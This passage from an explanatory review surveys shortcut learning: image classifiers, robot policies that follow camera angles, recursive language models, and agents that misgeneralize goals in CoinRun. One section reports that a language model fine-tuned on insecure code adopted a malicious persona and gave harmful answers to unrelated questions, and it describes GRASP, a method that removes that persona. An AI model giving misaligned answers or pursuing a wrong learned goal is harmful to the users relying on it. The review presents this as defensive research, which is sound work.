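Alavi also uses pretrained models to look for unknown shortcuts. A vision-language model captions images that the classifier gets wrong or labels with low confidence, and images that it gets right with high confidence. A language model uses the differences between the two sets of captions to suggest what the shortcut might be. An editing program then changes the suspected feature, and the classifier trains on the edited images. On Waterbirds and UrbanCars, this beat methods that use group labels when the edits were exact ones from the tools that built the benchmarks. With automatically generated edits, it did worse but still beat standard training on five of six benchmarks.

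This method needs no group labels, but the language model discards any guess that concerns the object itself, so it assumes that the object is the core feature and not the shortcut. Bad edits are also a risk. In one simulation with noiseless data, worst-group accuracy fell to zero when one of 1,000 edits changed the core feature but kept the old label.

### Do larger models do better?

Sarridis and colleagues measured the rank correlation between accuracy and each of two kinds of scale across their 194 models. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

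| Kind of scale | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Size of the training dataset | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |

Larger models generally did better with no planted shortcut or with one, but not with two. In UrbanCars, the correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 when the background and object both matched the car, and 0.16 when both conflicted with it. The correlations between dataset size and accuracy in the same two groups were 0.53 and 0.54.

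They also made 26 comparisons in which only the size of the model changed. Larger versions gained an average of 2.6 points on ImageNet and lost an average of 4.2 points on UrbanCars. The loss is weak evidence that size does harm, since scores rose in 12 comparisons and fell in 13, often by a lot. In one family, worst-group accuracy went from 82.4% to 34.4% and then to 50.4% as the model grew. A developer cannot count on size to remove shortcuts, but some models did well on both benchmarks, and the one with the highest score on CelebA also reached 86.4% on UrbanCars.

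Sarridis and colleagues credit careful selection of training data with gains of up to 25 points on UrbanCars, but that figure compares averages over different families of models. A closer comparison is between two collections of the same size from the same source, CommonPool-1B, which is unfiltered, and DataComp-1B, which is filtered. Models trained on the filtered data did much better on CelebA (81.1% against 52.7%), but both groups averaged 62.0% on UrbanCars.

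The wording of an instruction can also introduce a shortcut. Sarridis and colleagues avoided the words "urban" and "country" in their descriptions because they could describe the background as well as the car, and used car types such as "sedan" and "pickup" instead. Their models had at most 3.6 billion parameters, so the results may not hold for much larger proprietary systems.

A few words can also mislead a model that answers questions about images. *PragMatch* (2026) tests whether models can tell a sarcastic caption from one that doesn't fit the picture. Inserting a short, unsupported cue into the mismatched captions reduced the accuracy of LLaVA-v1.6-7B, a small open model, from 85.9% to as low as 9.4%. Two other models hardly changed their answers, but only because they called nearly every caption "not sarcastic".

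A model can score well on unfamiliar images while still relying on shortcuts. Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025), in *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, split images into frequencies, from broad patches of light and dark to fine detail. They found that networks could recognise some classes from about 5% of these frequencies, which mostly corresponded to textures. Relying on those frequencies worked well on out-of-distribution test sets that kept the textures, but hurt performance on sketches and cartoons.

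### Robots that follow the camera angle

A written instruction can help a model identify the intended feature only if the model uses it. Robotics provides a clear test of whether models do. A vision-language-action model receives camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements. Developers usually start from a pretrained vision-language model and train it further on recorded demonstrations.

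Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, studied Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million demonstrations from many laboratories. In a simulated scene, they told three policies trained on it to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead reached for a Coke can, a task that appears only in a different laboratory's part of the data.

The explanation is that each laboratory recorded a few tasks from a few camera positions, and these hardly overlap with anyone else's. The camera view therefore reveals the laboratory, which in turn narrows down the task. For two equally large sub-datasets that share no tasks and no viewpoints, Xing and colleagues measure the link between task and viewpoint as

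4 / (C + 4)

where C is the total variety of tasks and viewpoints within the two sub-datasets, in bits. If each has one task and one viewpoint, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the viewpoint fully determines the task. If each has four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints, C is 8 and the link falls to one third. The viewpoint still identifies the sub-dataset, however. To remove that clue, the sub-datasets have to share tasks or viewpoints.

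An experiment with a real robot arm supports this. Xing and colleagues fine-tuned π0, a policy already pretrained on large robot datasets, on two tasks, each filmed from a different angle. When they swapped the angles, the policy succeeded 20% of the time and often did the other task, which had been filmed from that angle in training. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both angles. Success rose to 75% and the shortcut disappeared, even though the original tasks still had one angle each. When they instead generated artificial views from the other angle, success rose to 55%.

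More variety can make performance worse. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of viewpoints from two to ten but used each viewpoint for only one task. Because the viewpoint then identified the task, the success rate of MiniVLA, a smaller policy, fell to zero in the swapped test.

Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of test to compare models in *When Listening Becomes Easier*. During training, each of two tasks had its own camera angle. During testing, they paired each instruction with the other task's angle and counted how often the robot attempted the task that matched the angle.

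They also tried a remedy called task scrubbing, in which a small extra network learns to identify the task from the visual features alone, while the visual part of the model learns to make this harder. This keeps the visual clues changing, so the instruction indicates the task more consistently. The table gives averages over three runs, in per cent, for the largest difference in angle.

| Model | Success, ordinary training | Shortcut used, ordinary training | Success, task scrubbing | Shortcut used, task scrubbing |
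|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | 10 | 0 | 73 | 0 |
| MiniVLA | 0 | 100 | 26 | 0 |
| π0 | 0 | 99 | 48 | 0 |
| π0.5 | 0 | 100 | 28 | 28 |

The models trained on the same demonstrations, so the data alone did not determine whether they learned the shortcut. General ability did not determine it either. SmolVLA avoided the shortcut although it is much smaller than π0 and π0.5, and replacing its vision-language model with Qwen2.5-VL, the strongest on general benchmarks, made the robot more likely to follow the camera angle. But SmolVLA had a success rate of 10%, so a policy can avoid the shortcut and still fail at the task.

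Task scrubbing also worked on a physical robot. When cup colour and background both indicated the task, one version of SmolVLA followed these cues every time in the swapped test. After scrubbing, it followed the instruction every time. The method was less reliable on π0.5, where one of three runs still had a shortcut rate of about 90%.

As these robots show, an instruction does not always add information. When each instruction in the fine-tuning data comes with its own camera angle, the demonstrations cannot show whether the robot should follow the instruction or the angle. Task scrubbing adds the assumption that the robot should follow the instruction. It also requires task labels, and Gerigk and colleagues chose its strength for each model partly by success in the swapped test, which a developer could not do without knowing the shortcut.

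### Shortcuts as shorter rules

More data may not help if all of it comes from the same narrow range. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a shortcut as a rule that agrees with the intended one on every training input but has a shorter description. Suppose the task is to accept strings of zeros followed by the same number of ones, and the training set contains every string of up to four characters. Only two, 01 and 0011, are correct, so a learner can list them. That list can be shorter than a rule that counts and compares, but it rejects 000111 and every longer correct string.

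Adding longer strings would help, but repeating the short ones would not, because the list never makes a mistake on them. To cover every string of up to 100 characters, the list would need 50 entries with 2,550 characters in total, while the general rule would stay the same length. A preference for short rules would then favour the general rule.

Yang and colleagues apply this idea to language models that solve a problem in steps. In ordinary chain-of-thought reasoning, the model can use everything it has written so far. A recursive model solves each subproblem in a fresh context and returns only the answer to the main problem. Access to the full text gives a model more opportunities for shortcuts, such as copying a number that happened to equal the final answer throughout training.

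They prove that if a learner that reads the full text finds a rule shorter than any rule that fits the training data from the subproblem alone, it must give a wrong answer to some subproblem from its training data when that subproblem appears by itself. Otherwise, the same rule would also work on the isolated subproblems, so it could not be shorter than every rule that does.

Small transformers were trained from scratch to evaluate arithmetic expressions, some as recursive models and others as chain-of-thought models. Both kinds were almost perfect on solutions of up to 595 tokens, the limit in training. On solutions 1.5 to 2 times as long, the recursive model was right 99.6% of the time and the chain-of-thought model 14.2%. In another test, an intermediate value equalled the answer in training but not in testing. The chain-of-thought model gave that value as its answer 92.7% of the time,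 while the recursive model was right 87.3% of the time.

The recursive model has an advantage because its designer decided in advance what each subproblem may depend on. Isolation would also remove any necessary information in the hidden text. The experiments show how such shortcuts arise, but not how often large pretrained language models use them.

### Removing a shortcut from fine-tuning

Pretraining can also help to detect a shortcut that arises in fine-tuning. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on code with hidden security flaws, and it began to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. This did not happen when the same kind of code was presented as teaching material. In *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026), Gilligan-Lee, Egan and colleagues treat the malicious persona behind the code as a shortcut, because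 it was present alongside the task in every training example.

Their method, GRASP, looks for the persona in the change that fine-tuning makes to the model's weights. The change to one layer is a matrix, which can be split into pairs of directions. Each pair has a "read" direction, the input pattern it responds to, and a "write" direction, the output pattern it adds. GRASP works in three steps:

1. Fine-tune the model in the ordinary way and record the weight change in each layer.
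2. Find the strongest pair of directions in each change.
3. Discard the changes and fine-tune again from the start, subtracting from every update the part that lies along that pair.

This leaves the original model's use of those directions intact and only stops fine-tuning from adding to it. The strongest pair belongs to the shortcut if three assumptions hold. The shortcut must push the weights in the same direction in every example. The task must be varied, so that its effect is spread over many directions. And the pretrained model must predict the shortcut poorly, so that the shortcut produces larger updates than the task does.

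Gilligan-Lee and colleagues prove a bound on how well the strongest pair matches the shortcut's true directions, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no match. The match is at least

1 − 2m / (a√r) − a term that shrinks as the dataset grows

where a is the average strength of the shortcut's push, m is the strength of the task's average push, and r is the number of directions over which the task is spread. If the shortcut is ten times as strong as the task and r is 25, the match is at least 0.96 for a large dataset. If they are equally strong and r is 4, the bound is 0, which is no guarantee at all.

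The table compares ordinary fine-tuning with GRASP on three datasets.

| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted effect | Ordinary | GRASP | Task performance, ordinary | Task performance, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers to general questions | 59.1% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers to general questions | 2.5% | 0.6% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
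| Right-leaning financial posts | Right-leaning answers on other political topics | 47.3% | 39.7% | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

The first result is the strongest, although the 59.1% includes incoherent answers and falls to 4.0% without them. GRASP also did better than a version that located the persona using labelled answers. The political result is more modest. The model gave right-leaning answers 33.6% of the time before fine-tuning, so GRASP removed a little over half of the shift. The model's financial advice scored 1.69 before fine-tuning, so both forms of training made it worse.

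Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider it an advantage that the bound becomes vacuous when the assumptions fail, because it then doesn't imply that the method has found a shortcut. But the algorithm still removes the strongest pair it finds. If a company fine-tuned a model on varied support chats to give it a particular tone, that tone might well be the strongest pair, and GRASP would remove it. The paper suggests that developers inspect the directions and use their knowledge of the task to decide whether to remove them.

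### The coin or the end of the level

An agent that learns by trial and error can also learn the wrong goal from a correct reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the player avoids obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level, so collecting it and reaching the end earned the same reward. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents still avoided the obstacles but usually ran past the coin to the end.

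In a second game, an agent had to choose between colour and shape, as in the digit example. Langosco and colleagues trained it to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It went to the gem 89% of the time. The training reward did not determine which choice was right.

In CoinRun, adding a few counterexamples by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of each level was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere. But when Langosco and colleagues similarly varied the goal's position in a maze, the agent kept relying on location until the region where the goal could appear was quite large.

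Later work added other kinds of information. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent learned to go to the coin after further training, without reward, on levels with the coin elsewhere. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues let the agent ask a supervisor for help. This consistently improved its performance, but methods that used the agent's internal state to decide when to ask only asked for help after it had made a mistake.

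Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, changed how training selects levels. In their example, each level is a maze where a mouse looks for cheese, which is nearly always in the corner. If the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the maximum average reward, so training may stop before correcting it. Their method instead uses a second program to choose the mazes with the greatest regret, which is the gap between the mouse's reward and the best possible reward. A mouse that always goes to the corner has high regret when the cheese is elsewhere, so it will face more of those mazes.

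They prove that an agent trained almost perfectly in this way will also do almost as well as possible on any other mix of the available mazes. In experiments, existing versions of the method were more robust than ordinary training but still sometimes produced agents that went to the corner. The developer does not need to know which wrong goal the agent might learn, but the proof assumes that mazes with the cheese elsewhere are available for training and that the reward in them is correct.
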